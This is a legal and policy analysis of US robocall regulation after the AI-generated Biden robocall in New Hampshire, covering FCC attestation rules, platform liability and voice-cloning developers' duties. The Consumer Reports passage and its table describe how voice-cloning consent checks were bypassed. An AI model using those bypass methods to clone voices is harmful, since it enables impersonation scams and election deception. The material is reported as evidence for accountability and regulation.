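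The majority's position has a different weakness because the notice doesn't settle which standard a carrier must meet. If every A-level attestation on an illegally spoofed call is improper, liability is strict, and a carrier that checks carefully but is deceived has still broken the rule. Yet the FCC faulted Lingo for lacking "reasonable" know-your-customer practices, which suggests a negligence standard. The FCC also claimed that knowing the customer would likely have exposed the hoax, but research on Life would probably have turned up nothing alarming. Lingo would have had to check the number itself, or ask Life who its client was and what right that client had to the number.

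The majority probably read the standard correctly, and Simington was right that it gave carriers little practical guidance. The settlement ended the case before the commission made a final decision or a court reviewed one, so the legal question remains open.

### From one company's promises to a general duty

A know-your-customer rule already applied to every originating provider in January 2024. It requires providers to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, including knowing those customers and exercising due diligence. It does not list documents to collect or facts to verify.

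The FCC first sought a penalty under that rule in February 2025, shortly after Carr became chairman. It proposed to fine Telnyx nearly $4.5 million over allegedly fraudulent robocalls from the company's network, according to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes First-of-Its-Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider*. Even with Carr in charge, the agency again proposed a penalty before spelling out the duty.

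The rulemaking Simington wanted began about two years after the Lingo notice. The FCC's *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026), adopted on 30 April, asks whether originating providers must collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume customers would also state the purpose of their calls and the internet address they will call from. Carriers would verify these details and keep the records for four years after the customer leaves, because the government has four years to act on spoofing. The FCC based the proposal on banks' checks against money laundering. It cites the Lingo decree when asking whether businesses should also supply a registration number.

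The proposal also lists warning signs, including a virtual office, a new website and payment in cryptocurrency. It would set a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call. At that rate, the 2,000 calls in the Lingo case would have led to a $5 million base fine, although the FCC charged Lingo under a different rule.

In the same document, the FCC says it expects its changes to "eliminate confusion" where the current rule is ambiguous. That supports Simington's complaint, at least about the know-your-customer practices that the Lingo notice relied on heavily. The agency also asks whether a carrier that completes the required checks should have a safe harbor from penalties if a customer deceives it anyway. A safe harbor would move the duty closer to a negligence standard, but it would also encourage some carriers to complete the checklist and ignore evidence of a customer's wrongdoing.

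Identity checks work best against callers who hide who they are. Kramer did not hide his identity from Voice Broadcasting, which had known him since 2010 and could have given his name to any carrier that asked. The part of the proposal closest to his case is the question of whether carriers should learn more about customers that use dialling platforms whose own checks are weak. Even then, a carrier could have known exactly who Kramer was and still not discovered that the number belonged to someone else.

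A second proposal, the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), deals with attestation directly. Adopted as a proposal on 20 May, it would write the attestation levels into the agency's own rules, so carriers would no longer depend on an industry document to learn what level A requires. It would also raise the standards for using the levels, set specific checks on upstream providers (the phone companies from which a carrier receives calls), and strengthen the Governance Authority's oversight.

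Attorneys general from 49 states and territories want strict versions of these duties. They argue that some phone companies ignore scam calls because carrying them is profitable (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC*). That is a good reason to doubt that voluntary standards will be enough, since a carrier that turns away a suspicious customer loses revenue that a less careful competitor may gain.

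### Voxbeam and the robocall database

The case against Voxbeam, a Florida wholesale carrier, depends on a much simpler check. An American carrier may accept calls that display American numbers directly from a foreign phone company only if that company is listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which anyone can search. The FCC has enforced this rule since April 2023.

Axfone, a Czech company, has never been listed. It had been a Voxbeam customer since 2012 but stopped sending calls after November 2018. Then, between 31 March and 2 April 2025, it sent Voxbeam 60,873 calls to American numbers. Many displayed the numbers of Bank of America, Chase and other large institutions. An earlier traceback of a suspected bank impersonation call had led to Axfone, which gave its customer's name as "Tyler Perry", which is also the name of a famous American film-maker.

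Voxbeam admitted that it had not checked the database. It described the traffic as an exploit of a dormant account, and it blocked Axfone about twelve hours after the first traceback request. The FCC's *In the Matter of Voxbeam Telecommunications Inc* (2026), released on 2 April, proposed a $4.5 million penalty. The agency multiplied the $2,500 base fine by 2,250 verified calls, then took 20% off the $5,625,000 total for the quick response. It concluded that a check would have prevented 60,873 spoofed calls, but its staff had verified only the 2,250.

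The objection that Carr and Simington raised in Lingo's case is weak here because the FCC had adopted both the duty and the base fine through rulemaking before the calls took place, and a carrier can tell in advance whether it is complying. But a carrier can easily follow this duty and may still learn little about the caller. Any company can write a respectable description of its anti-robocall measures, and SK Teleco, the carrier behind some of the fake Walmart calls, was in the database until the FCC removed it.

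The attorneys general have made the same point to the FCC. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) summarises comments that 49 of them filed in November on the FCC's proposed changes. They want the FCC to vet each filing before a company can send calls. Companies would have to disclose related firms and outside companies they use, show that they are solvent, and take responsibility for filings that others submit for them. The attorneys general also want old filings made public to help investigators notice when the people behind a banned carrier return under a new name.

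Enforcement has also increased. In 2025 the task force of attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 small providers that were neglecting basic FCC requirements. In late October 2026 the FCC ordered six of them to fix their failings or risk losing access to the American network.

### Access to phone numbers

On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting American phone numbers directly (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). 720 The Voice's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026) adds that the decision also restricts providers that use equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. Since 2015, internet phone companies have been able to get numbers from the numbering administrators without going through another carrier. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Weighs New Security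 Checks for Direct U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026), the draft before the vote also required national-security certifications and changed how the agency approves applicants. The FCC's announcement of the draft gave no effective date.

The vote concerns callers who hold numbers. It matters for attestation because a carrier can truthfully give level A to a scammer whose number was properly assigned. It would not have affected Kramer, who displayed someone else's number.

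The duties and penalties in this section had the following status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Signing calls on internet-based networks | In force since June 2021 |
| General duty to know customers and prevent illegal calls | In force, with no set list of checks |
| Refusing calls with US numbers from unlisted foreign providers | In force; enforced since April 2023 |
| Level A only for numbers the carrier itself supplied | Binding on Lingo alone |
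| Identity documents, four-year records and $2,500 per call | Proposed; comments closed in July 2026 |
| FCC definitions of the attestation levels and specific checks on upstream providers | Proposed in May 2026 |
| Stricter entry to the robocall database | Proposed; attorneys general commented in November 2026 |
| $4.5 million penalty for Voxbeam | Proposed in April 2026 |
| Bar on direct number access for three Chinese carriers | Adopted on 19 November 2026; effective date not given in the draft's announcement |

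A later section considers whether the FCC's fines bind the companies that receive them.

### How often robocalls carry level A

The best regular figures come from TransNexus, a call-authentication vendor that gathers data from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) describes calls that those companies received from 1,557 other providers. The figures cover all signed robocalls, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders, so they do not give the rate for illegal calls alone.

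TransNexus separately tracks the providers that sign the most robocalls. These providers gave level A to most of their robocalls in April, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026), and to almost all of them in July, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports 27% at level C and very few at level B, which leaves roughly 70% at level A. The company put the system's overall coverage of the country's traffic at 54.8% in August, up from 42.3% in April.

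These shares are hard to interpret without the share of ordinary calls that carry level A. TNS, which supplies call analysis to carriers, reported in February 2025 that seven of the largest American carriers had signed 86% of the traffic between them, and that 95% of the traffic carried level A. Most of those calls were presumably genuine. Level A is therefore the normal label for a call from a big carrier, and it is also common on robocalls.

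A rough calculation suggests that a call with a level A label is only slightly less likely to be a robocall than the average signed call. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 signed calls are robocalls, and that 70 of them carry level A. If 95% of the other 900 calls also carry it, that adds 855, for a total of 925. About 7.6% of those 925 calls are robocalls, compared with 10% of all signed calls. With July's figures the difference would almost disappear. Level C is more useful as a warning, because 27 of the robocalls would carry it, along with at most 45 other calls, so more than a third of level C calls would be robocalls. The percentages come from different years and different groups of carriers, so the result is only illustrative.

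Carriers seem to have noticed the problem. TNS's 2026 report lists "Decreased Trust in Attestation" among the year's trends and describes a gap between the largest carriers and smaller ones in how much of their traffic is signed.

An illegal call can get level A because the originating provider did not check the number, as happened with Lingo. Tighter attestation rules should reduce that. But a fraudster can also rent a number under a real or invented company name and use it for a scam. The carrier's level A is then accurate, because it means only that the caller has the right to use the number, not that the caller is honest. Signed identifiers for AI agents, discussed in a later section, have the same limitation.

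## When a calling platform is liable for its client's calls

A carrier that signs a call makes a statement of its own, which a regulator can check. Voice Broadcasting and Life, the companies between Steve Kramer and the carriers, made no such statement about the New Hampshire calls. To hold them responsible, the League of Women Voters had to show that the law treated their client's calls as partly theirs. The League's most direct route was the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which applies to whoever "initiates" certain automated calls but does not define the word.

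### The ban on artificial voices

The Act's consent rule for home lines covers any call that uses "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and a parallel provision covers cellphones. Emergency calls are exempt, and the FCC can add other exemptions.

According to the FCC's consumer guide *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, a campaign may play a recorded message to a landline without consent but needs consent to play it to a cellphone. All three voters who joined the League's lawsuit took the fake Biden call on a landline, so the companies could argue that they had not needed consent.

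In February 2024, a few weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the Act. According to a law firm's summary, *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts*, a caller using such a voice must get consent first unless an exemption applies. The caller must also disclose who is responsible for the call and, in certain cases, give the recipient a way to refuse further calls.

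The ruling got much of its publicity from the Biden recording, but the League's case did not depend on the ruling. Kramer's message was prerecorded, so the Act would have covered it even if a human impressionist had read the script. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a conversation, because they compose each reply during the call. Without the ruling, a caller might have argued that the Act did not apply because nothing was prerecorded.

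### Who initiates a call

The FCC first addressed the question in 2013, in a ruling about Dish Network, a satellite-television company whose independent retailers used telemarketing. The agency said that a person or company initiates a call by taking "the steps necessary to physically place" it. A minor role in the chain of events that leads to a call is generally not enough.

Under that definition, Dish did not necessarily initiate its retailers' calls, but the FCC added that a seller could still be vicariously liable for such calls under ordinary agency law. A seller could be liable if it had engaged the telemarketer to act for it and controlled the work, if it had led people to believe that the telemarketer spoke for it, or if it had knowingly accepted the benefit of the calls afterwards.

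Agency law suits a case against the client because it makes the client liable for calls that another party makes on its behalf. The magistrate judge used it that way against Kramer, who had defaulted. It is an awkward basis for suing a calling platform, because the platform is usually the party hired to make the calls.

A platform's position under the 2013 ruling therefore depends on what it does for its clients. Suppose one company rents out software, and the client uploads a recording, chooses the numbers and presses start. A second company receives the recording, the list of numbers and a timetable by email, then sets up and starts the calls itself. The second company has physically placed the calls, whereas the first can argue that its client did.

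In 2015 the FCC made that answer less certain. It said that someone who did not physically place a call could be "so involved" in placing it as to be deemed to have initiated it, and that this decision should consider all the circumstances and the purposes of the Act. Relevant factors include whether the person deliberately enabled fraudulent spoofing and whether a company offering a calling platform knowingly allowed clients to use it for unlawful purposes.

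The 2015 ruling gives no formula for weighing these factors. In *Cunningham v. Montes* (2019), a federal court in Wisconsin conceded that the ruling would not produce easy answers in close cases, but wrote that a provider "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers". The court drew two principles from the ruling. Those who control specific calls or are deeply involved in making them are liable, and so are those who knowingly let others use a dialling system for prohibited robocalls.

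### The order of 26 March 2025

Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire to dismiss the League's claims, and on 26 March 2025 Judge Steven McAuliffe refused. He did not find either company liable, because at that stage the League's allegations only had to be plausible. Both companies settled before trial.

The first dispute was over standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The three voters met this requirement even though the call had not fooled them, because the Voting Rights Act forbids attempts at intimidation as well as successful ones. For the telephone claim, receiving an unlawful call was a sufficient injury.

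McAuliffe called the League's own standing "a much closer call". In 2024 the Supreme Court had held that an organisation cannot create an injury for itself by spending money to oppose something it dislikes. The League had altered its voter-information website, written an alert about deceptive robocalls and trained staff to track them. The issue was whether the calls had interfered with its work or it had simply chosen to respond to them. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc had concluded in 2024 that the calls did not interfere with the League's core mission, which she defined as registering voters. McAuliffe defined its core work more broadly, to include fighting voter suppression and advising people about voting, and found that the calls had directly interfered with it.

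The two judges also applied different tests. Saint-Marc was considering a preliminary injunction, an order made before trial, and so required a clear showing of likely future harm. McAuliffe only had to decide whether the League had plausibly described harm that had already happened. Even so, McAuliffe's approach would help many advocacy groups get into court, because a group can describe its mission broadly.

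The companies argued that the message was not voter intimidation because it was at most misinformation and threatened nobody. McAuliffe relied on a New York case, *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, about robocalls that warned of legal and economic consequences for people who voted by mail. That court held that intimidation includes any message that a reasonable recipient would understand as a threat of injury, violent or not, meant to deter voting. In McAuliffe's view, the fake Biden message threatened voters with the loss or dilution of their November vote if they voted in the primary.

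This is probably the part of the order most open to challenge. The earlier calls warned that someone would act against the voter, but the Biden message mentioned no reprisal, and a listener could take "save your vote" as bad tactical advice from a politician. Still, a person who believed that voting in January would use up their November vote had a strong reason to stay home. A trial would have had to establish how reasonable listeners understood the words.

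McAuliffe assumed, for the purpose of the motion, that neither company had physically initiated the calls, but noted that the plaintiffs might later prove otherwise. The FCC had written, in its case against Kramer, that Voice Broadcasting "had initiated 9,581 calls" using Life's services and equipment. McAuliffe then applied the broader 2015 test and held that the complaint alleged enough knowledge and involvement to meet it.

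That conclusion rested mostly on the opt-out sentence Voice Broadcasting had added to the recording, which implied that somebody there was familiar with the content. The complaint also alleged that Voice Broadcasting used spoofing technology to conceal its clients' identities. The allegations against Life were less substantial. The complaint alleged that Life supplied the communications service behind Voice Broadcasting's platform, that the two were effectively the same company, and that regulators had cited Life before over robocalls.

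A platform can be familiar with a message without knowingly allowing an unlawful one. To meet the FCC's factor at trial, the League would have needed evidence that someone at Voice Broadcasting realised that Biden had not recorded the message, that Kramer had no right to use the number, or that the call was illegal for another reason. The edit makes it more plausible that someone had such knowledge, but does not prove it.

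The added sentence caused the companies a second problem. They argued that the calls were political and therefore exempt from the consent rule on landlines. McAuliffe did not decide whether a fake message from a president qualifies, because even exempt calls must offer a proper way to opt out. The rules require an automated system that lets the recipient opt out by voice or by pressing a key, then adds the number to a do-not-call list and ends the call at once. A message left on an answering machine must also give a toll-free number connected to that system. The number in the added sentence was Kathy Sullivan's personal mobile, which was plainly neither toll-free nor connected to such a system. McAuliffe did not discuss in the order whether the sentence's other option, pressing two, worked. That might have mattered for people who answered in person, though not for those who found the message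 on a machine.

Voice Broadcasting added the sentence in an apparent attempt to follow the rules, but doing so created the best evidence against it. A platform that never opened its clients' recordings would have left less evidence of what it knew. If courts hold platforms liable only for what they knew, some will avoid reviewing their clients' recordings.

The League also sued under New Hampshire's election laws, which partly avoid that problem. Under one, nobody may "deliver or knowingly cause to be delivered" a recorded political message that fails to name its sponsor within 30 seconds. On its face, "knowingly" applies to causing delivery and may not apply to delivering. The other law, on misrepresenting where a campaign call comes from, does require knowledge. McAuliffe let both claims proceed without deciding the scope of the first law.

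### The conduit defence

Phone companies have long answered such claims by saying that they only carry what others send. Lingo Telecom (2024) made this argument forcefully in an October brief opposing the League's request for an injunction against distributing unlawful calls.

Lingo argued that it could not lawfully check whether a voice was human, synthetic or recorded, because the federal Wiretap Act generally prohibits a phone company from intercepting the content of calls. It also argued that listening would often not reveal whether a call was fraudulent. A call asking for money might be "criminal fraud or a grandson talking with indulgent grandparents", and the words could be identical. A false number does not prove bad intent either, because people may lawfully hide their own numbers for privacy.

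Earlier rulings also supported Lingo. In the 2015 ruling, the FCC said that intermediaries generally do not initiate calls when they do not control the recipients, timing or content. Lingo controlled none of these, and the League's own motion said that Voice Broadcasting had initiated the calls. In *Walsh v. TelTech* (2016), the federal appeals court whose decisions bind New Hampshire considered SpoofCard, a service that a harasser had used to disguise her number. By Lingo's account, the court held that the service had not caused the victim's injury, because it had both legitimate and illegitimate uses. Lingo argued that a mistaken attestation was even less directly connected to the harm, and that no voter had felt intimidated by one.

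Lingo's most ambitious argument relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people say. Lingo reasoned that attestations work only on internet-based networks, so by the League's own allegations, the calls had passed through an online service. It invoked Section 230 against the election-law claims but not the telephone claim.

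The defence is persuasive against the charge that Lingo initiated the calls or intimidated anyone. It is much weaker against the FCC's complaint about attestation, because Lingo did not need to listen to calls to check a customer's right to use a number. It also gives little help to Voice Broadcasting, which received the recording as a file before any call began. Playing a client's file to approve it is not wiretapping, and the company had already edited this recording.

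Two other cases show when a platform's defense that it is a mere conduit may fail. In *Hurley v. Messer* (2018), a federal court in West Virginia considered claims against Callcentric and RingCentral, which provide phone service over the internet. The plaintiff alleged that both companies knew about illegal robocalls, had the right to control them and let them go out through numbers the companies had assigned. The companies replied that they were just a conduit. The judge held that the allegations, if true, described platforms that had knowingly allowed unlawful use.

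Florida's attorney general made more specific allegations against Smartbiz, another internet phone company. The attorney general alleged that Smartbiz had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls on its network, yet kept connecting and profiting from such calls and refused to set up a way to check for them. In 2023 a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss the case, citing the company's high involvement and actual notice. Neither the Florida nor the West Virginia ruling found a company liable, since both came at the same early stage as McAuliffe's.

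The League counts about 690 notices to Lingo, more than Smartbiz received, but the totals are a poor basis for comparing the two companies without the number of calls each carried and what it did after each notice. A carrier can receive hundreds of notices even if it investigates and drops the offending customer every time, and its conduct is easier to defend than that of a carrier that ignores ten notices about the same customer. Lingo had no earlier notice about Kramer, and it told the court that it cut off Life immediately after learning of the New Hampshire calls.

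McAuliffe did not rule on Lingo's arguments in this order, which concerned only the motion by Voice Broadcasting and Life. Lingo settled separately with the plaintiffs and also settled with the FCC.

### What Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted

The two remaining companies settled in May 2025. In the *Consent Judgment* (2025), which the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire entered on 23 May, they acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters in violation of" the Voting Rights Act. The acknowledgement describes Kramer as the orchestrator and does not state that either company broke the law. The judgment orders no payment, and each side bore its own legal costs.

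The fixed damages for three voters were small. The telephone statute allows $500 a call, which a court can triple, and the two state laws each set a minimum of $1,000. If each voter had received one call and won triple damages and both state minimums, the total would have been $10,500, before any punitive damages or legal fees. At $500 for each of the 9,581 calls, the total would have been about $4.8 million, but far more people would have had to sue.

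The companies did accept a detailed set of duties:

- A compliance team must work throughout legal dialling hours, from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. Central Time, with training in how to recognise deceptive messages.
- Clients must sign a statement for each number they want to display, and software must confirm that the client using a number is the one that signed for it.
- An employee must listen to each campaign's recording and check the client and the number before approving the calls.
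- If the review finds spoofing or intimidation, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client's future business and alert the authorities.

The same companies had earlier called such a review unworkable. Their agreement to carry it out undermines that claim, though it does not prove that a smaller platform could afford one. The judgment sets no end date for these terms, and breaking them would be contempt of court.

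These checks might have stopped Kramer, most likely through the trained reviewer. A reviewer who heard Biden's voice telling Democrats to stay away from a primary, in a recording from a consultant with no visible link to the Biden campaign, would have had good reason to call and check. The signed statements would probably not have stopped him, since a client prepared to impersonate a president would presumably sign a false form. The software compares one client record with another but doesn't establish who owns the number. The judgment also binds only these two companies, so a client they reject can look for another platform.

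### Courts after McLaughlin

Four weeks after the consent judgment, the Supreme Court changed how judges must treat the FCC rulings McAuliffe had relied on. The case, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), concerned unwanted faxes. The FCC had ruled in 2019 that the Act's restrictions did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial judge had considered himself bound by that ruling.

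The reason was a separate statute, the Hobbs Act, which requires direct challenges to FCC orders to be filed in a court of appeals within 60 days. Many courts had inferred that a trial judge in an ordinary lawsuit had to accept the FCC's interpretation, even if the people in that lawsuit had never had a chance to challenge it. The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Trial courts must now decide for themselves whether the FCC's interpretation is correct, giving it appropriate respect but not having to follow it.

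The effect will differ between the FCC's rulings. Courts should still accept vicarious liability, because it comes from agency law that they apply to many other statutes. They will probably also accept the ruling on AI voices, since "artificial" naturally describes software-generated speech. They are more likely to reject the idea that a platform can be "deemed" to have initiated a call. That wording is the FCC's, and a judge could decide that initiating a call means only placing it.

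That would matter most to a platform whose clients control their own dialling, and to an equipment supplier such as Life. Voice Broadcasting would gain less if, as the FCC wrote, it placed the calls itself. Carriers face some risk too, because it was also the FCC that said intermediaries generally do not initiate calls, and a judge who reads "initiate" broadly could now disregard that statement.

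The FCC has reason to explain its interpretations more carefully. Its draft order released in September 2026, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), would let callers treat a request to stop one kind of informational robocall as applying only to that kind. The FCC defends the change as "the better reading" of the Act, an argument meant for judges who will read the statute themselves.

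The FCC has a stronger legal basis for creating exemptions than for defining terms, because Congress expressly gave it the power to create exemptions. A party that wants to make AI-voiced calls lawful therefore has good reason to ask for an exemption.

### The petition to drop consent for political calls

Club for Growth, a conservative economic-policy group, asked the FCC for a waiver on 31 August 2026. The waiver described in the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) would let callers use an artificial or prerecorded voice, including one generated by AI, for noncommercial political calls to cellphones without prior consent. It would apply to callers generally, whatever their party.

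The petition was still undecided in the latest accounts. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed it as pending on 20 October, the day after the comment period closed. On 30 October, four days before the midterm elections, EPIC, a privacy group, reported that it had urged the FCC to deny the request in full. Club for Growth had wanted to use the calls before those elections, but the FCC's description of the request includes no expiry date.

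The group proposes the conditions that already apply to calls to landlines. A caller could make no more than three calls to a line in 30 days, and would have to provide an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list. The group's president, David McIntosh, argued that the FCC should treat political speech at least as well as it treats automated calls about deliveries and bank accounts, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The group also says that AI voices would help campaigns reach voters in more languages.

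The comparison with deliveries is partly fair, since the existing exemptions do favor certain subjects. But someone expecting a parcel usually wants to hear about it, while an unsolicited campaign call is closer to the intrusion that Congress meant to prevent. Political consultants have also made the constitutional argument before, in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), when they asked the Supreme Court to strike down the cellphone ban because Congress had exempted calls collecting government-backed debt. The Court struck down the exemption, as a 2024 FCC proposal notes, and left the ban in place.

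Rouzer (2026) objects in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (National Consumer Law Center) that the three-call limit would do little because so many committees, campaigns and nonprofits could each make three calls. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, which is a long time just before an election. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that granting the petition could weaken a major deterrent, even though some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply.

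A repeat of the New Hampshire calls would still be unlawful under the petition. Displaying Sullivan's number to deceive people would still be illegal spoofing, and an opt-out that sent them to her mobile would still break the conditions. But the petition would remove the simplest claim against a platform that dials cellphones for political clients, which is that the recipient never agreed to the call. The cap on calls would do little to replace that claim. If each client counts as a separate caller, a platform working for 50 campaigns could call the same phone 150 times in a month without exceeding any client's limit.

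## What model developers and hosting platforms owe to third parties

Voice Broadcasting and Life eventually promised to listen to their clients' recordings. Nobody obtained a similar promise from ElevenLabs, whose software produced the imitation of President Biden. The FCC named ElevenLabs in its order against Steve Kramer but sought penalties only from Kramer and Lingo, and the League of Women Voters did not sue ElevenLabs.

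The statutes used in these cases largely explain why none was brought against ElevenLabs. The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false number with intent to cause harm, a violation that "is not dependent on the content of the call", and ElevenLabs had helped only with the content. Lingo's case was about attestation. The League's claims covered those who initiate robocalls, intimidate voters or deliver unlabelled political messages, and ElevenLabs had directly done none of these. A case against it would have needed a different basis, such as a duty of care towards people who had never used its product.

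### ElevenLabs' safeguards

ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording within days and already had a public tool for recognising audio made with its software. Both measures help only after someone has made a recording, and none of the company's safeguards stopped Paul Carpenter from making this one.

Later in 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used several cloning tools to try to produce false statements in politicians' voices. It succeeded in 80% of its tests, according to its report *Leading AI voice cloning tools easily manipulated to produce convincing election disinformation*. Aleksandra Pedraszewska, ElevenLabs' head of AI safety, welcomed the findings and said the company was improving its safeguards, including a feature that blocks certain voices (Value the Markets' *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies*).

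Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* lists four protections the company had described by 2025: customer screening, a "voice captcha" that asks the speaker to read a prompt, a block on "no-go voices" belonging to public figures, and signed metadata attached to its files. The metadata would not have helped anyone in New Hampshire, because a phone call carries the sound of a recording but not its metadata. The no-go list is the most relevant to Kramer's scheme because, if it works, it would stop a repeat with a president's voice. It would not protect a private person whose voice is cloned for a fake call asking relatives for help.

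In an April 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a no-go voice it had detected, how many it had stopped in real time, and what success rate it estimated. Her questions suggest that the company had not made those figures public. Hassan sent similar letters to three competitors, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) notes that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing.

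Hassan also asked whether ElevenLabs' contracts settle who is liable for misuse. A contract can require a customer to reimburse the company, but it can't take away the rights of someone who never signed it, such as Kathy Sullivan or a voter who received the call.

### The Consumer Reports test

The best comparison of safeguards across the industry comes from Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises its March 2025 assessment of six voice-cloning services. The researchers tried to use existing audio of an employee to clone their voice with each product, as a scammer might do with a clip from social media.

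| Service | What it required before cloning | How a user could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement that the user had the right to clone the voice | Tick the box |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | Play an old recording from a computer |
| Descript | A recording of a specific consent statement | Have a clone from another service read the statement |

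Only Descript asked for anything like proof of consent. NBC Miami described its check as somewhat effective, while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) stressed that users could easily bypass it. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the check adds a step for dishonest users, but four of the other products tested would have made that step easy. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address, according to Claburn.

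ElevenLabs is in the first row despite its voice captcha, probably because it used the captcha for its higher-quality cloning service and only a tick box for its instant one. The test was limited to one person's voice, and it measured whether misuse was possible but not how often it happened.

Consumer Reports does not appear to have repeated the full test. Students at UCLA's law school re-examined one of the six products, Speechify, for a complaint to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Speechify now asked users to read a script aloud, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), but the software did not check whether the words matched, and users could upload an old recording instead. The students cloned Biden's voice from a speech and used it to recreate the New Hampshire robocall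 message. They also used cloned and ready-made voices to read scripts from known scams, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money.

The complaint presents one side's case, and no authority has yet adopted its legal conclusions. But the Biden recording is strong evidence that in 2026 at least one commercial product would do what ElevenLabs' software had done in 2024.

### Negligence

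When someone else chooses to misuse a general-purpose tool, it is hard to prove that the developer owed the victim a duty, that it failed to take reasonable care, or that this failure caused the victim's loss.

American courts generally impose no duty to protect a stranger from a third person's wrongdoing unless the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. The rule protects a company less if it helped create the danger. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had lost money after clicking on fraudulent stock advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped write. Judge Richard Seeborg let their negligence claim continue in March 2026 because they alleged that Meta "did more than just sit idle", so they did not need to show a special relationship (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). A person deceived by a cloned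 voice could make a similar argument, since the speech engine produced the voice.

The claimant would then have to show that the company's safeguards were unreasonable. Descript's consent statement would help the claimant, because it shows that a better check was practical. But a developer could reply that four of the six leading products used a tick box. Courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, although they can find a whole industry careless.

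Causation and loss may be harder still. Hassan's letter describes a New York man who took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that relatives were in trouble. Victims believed that AI had imitated the relatives' voices. To sue a developer, they would have to find out which product made the voices, and few people record such calls. They would then have to show that a better check would have stopped the scammer rather than sending him to a competitor. Even then, many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The three New Hampshire voters who sued Kramer would have faced a more basic problem, because the call neither fooled them nor cost them money.

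### Product liability

Product liability focuses on a defect in the product that caused the injury rather than on the company's conduct. If software works as its makers intended, the claim would normally be for defective design. In many states, the claimant then has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger without making the product much less useful.

A developer can first argue that software is not a product. Traditional product law was written for physical goods, and courts disagree about whether it covers apps and AI models. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would classify AI systems as products, according to NBC News' *Senators demand answers from AI companies on how they're combating scammers*. A developer can also argue that a voice engine that accurately reads out the text it receives has no defect, just as a kitchen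 knife is not defective merely because someone can stab with it.

The knife comparison works best when the maker cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones. A knife maker cannot check how each knife is used, but a commercial voice service handles every request on its own computers and could refuse some of them. That makes it easier to propose an alternative design, such as blocking certain voices or checking for consent before cloning a new one. It is harder to determine how many lawful uses that design would also prevent.

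A design claim is probably stronger against an image generator that undresses people in photographs. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, sued Musk's company xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026 over images made with its chatbot, Grok. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* discusses the suit as a possible design-defect case. Few lawful uses require undressing a real person without consent, so refusing such requests would have little effect on honest users. xAI also restricted the feature after the scandal. In federal court, a plaintiff can't use a later fix to prove that the original design was defective, but may use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

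### The Rytr case

The FTC has another option, which it calls "means and instrumentalities". A company that gives others the means to mislead the public can itself violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC does not have to identify an injured customer who wants to sue. But private people cannot enforce Section 5, and a political robocall such as Kramer's probably falls outside it because he was not selling anything.

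In September 2024 the FTC used this theory against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing service included a tool that turned a few details from a user into a polished review or testimonial. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC alleged that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and the order that took effect in December 2024 banned it from offering any review-generating service.

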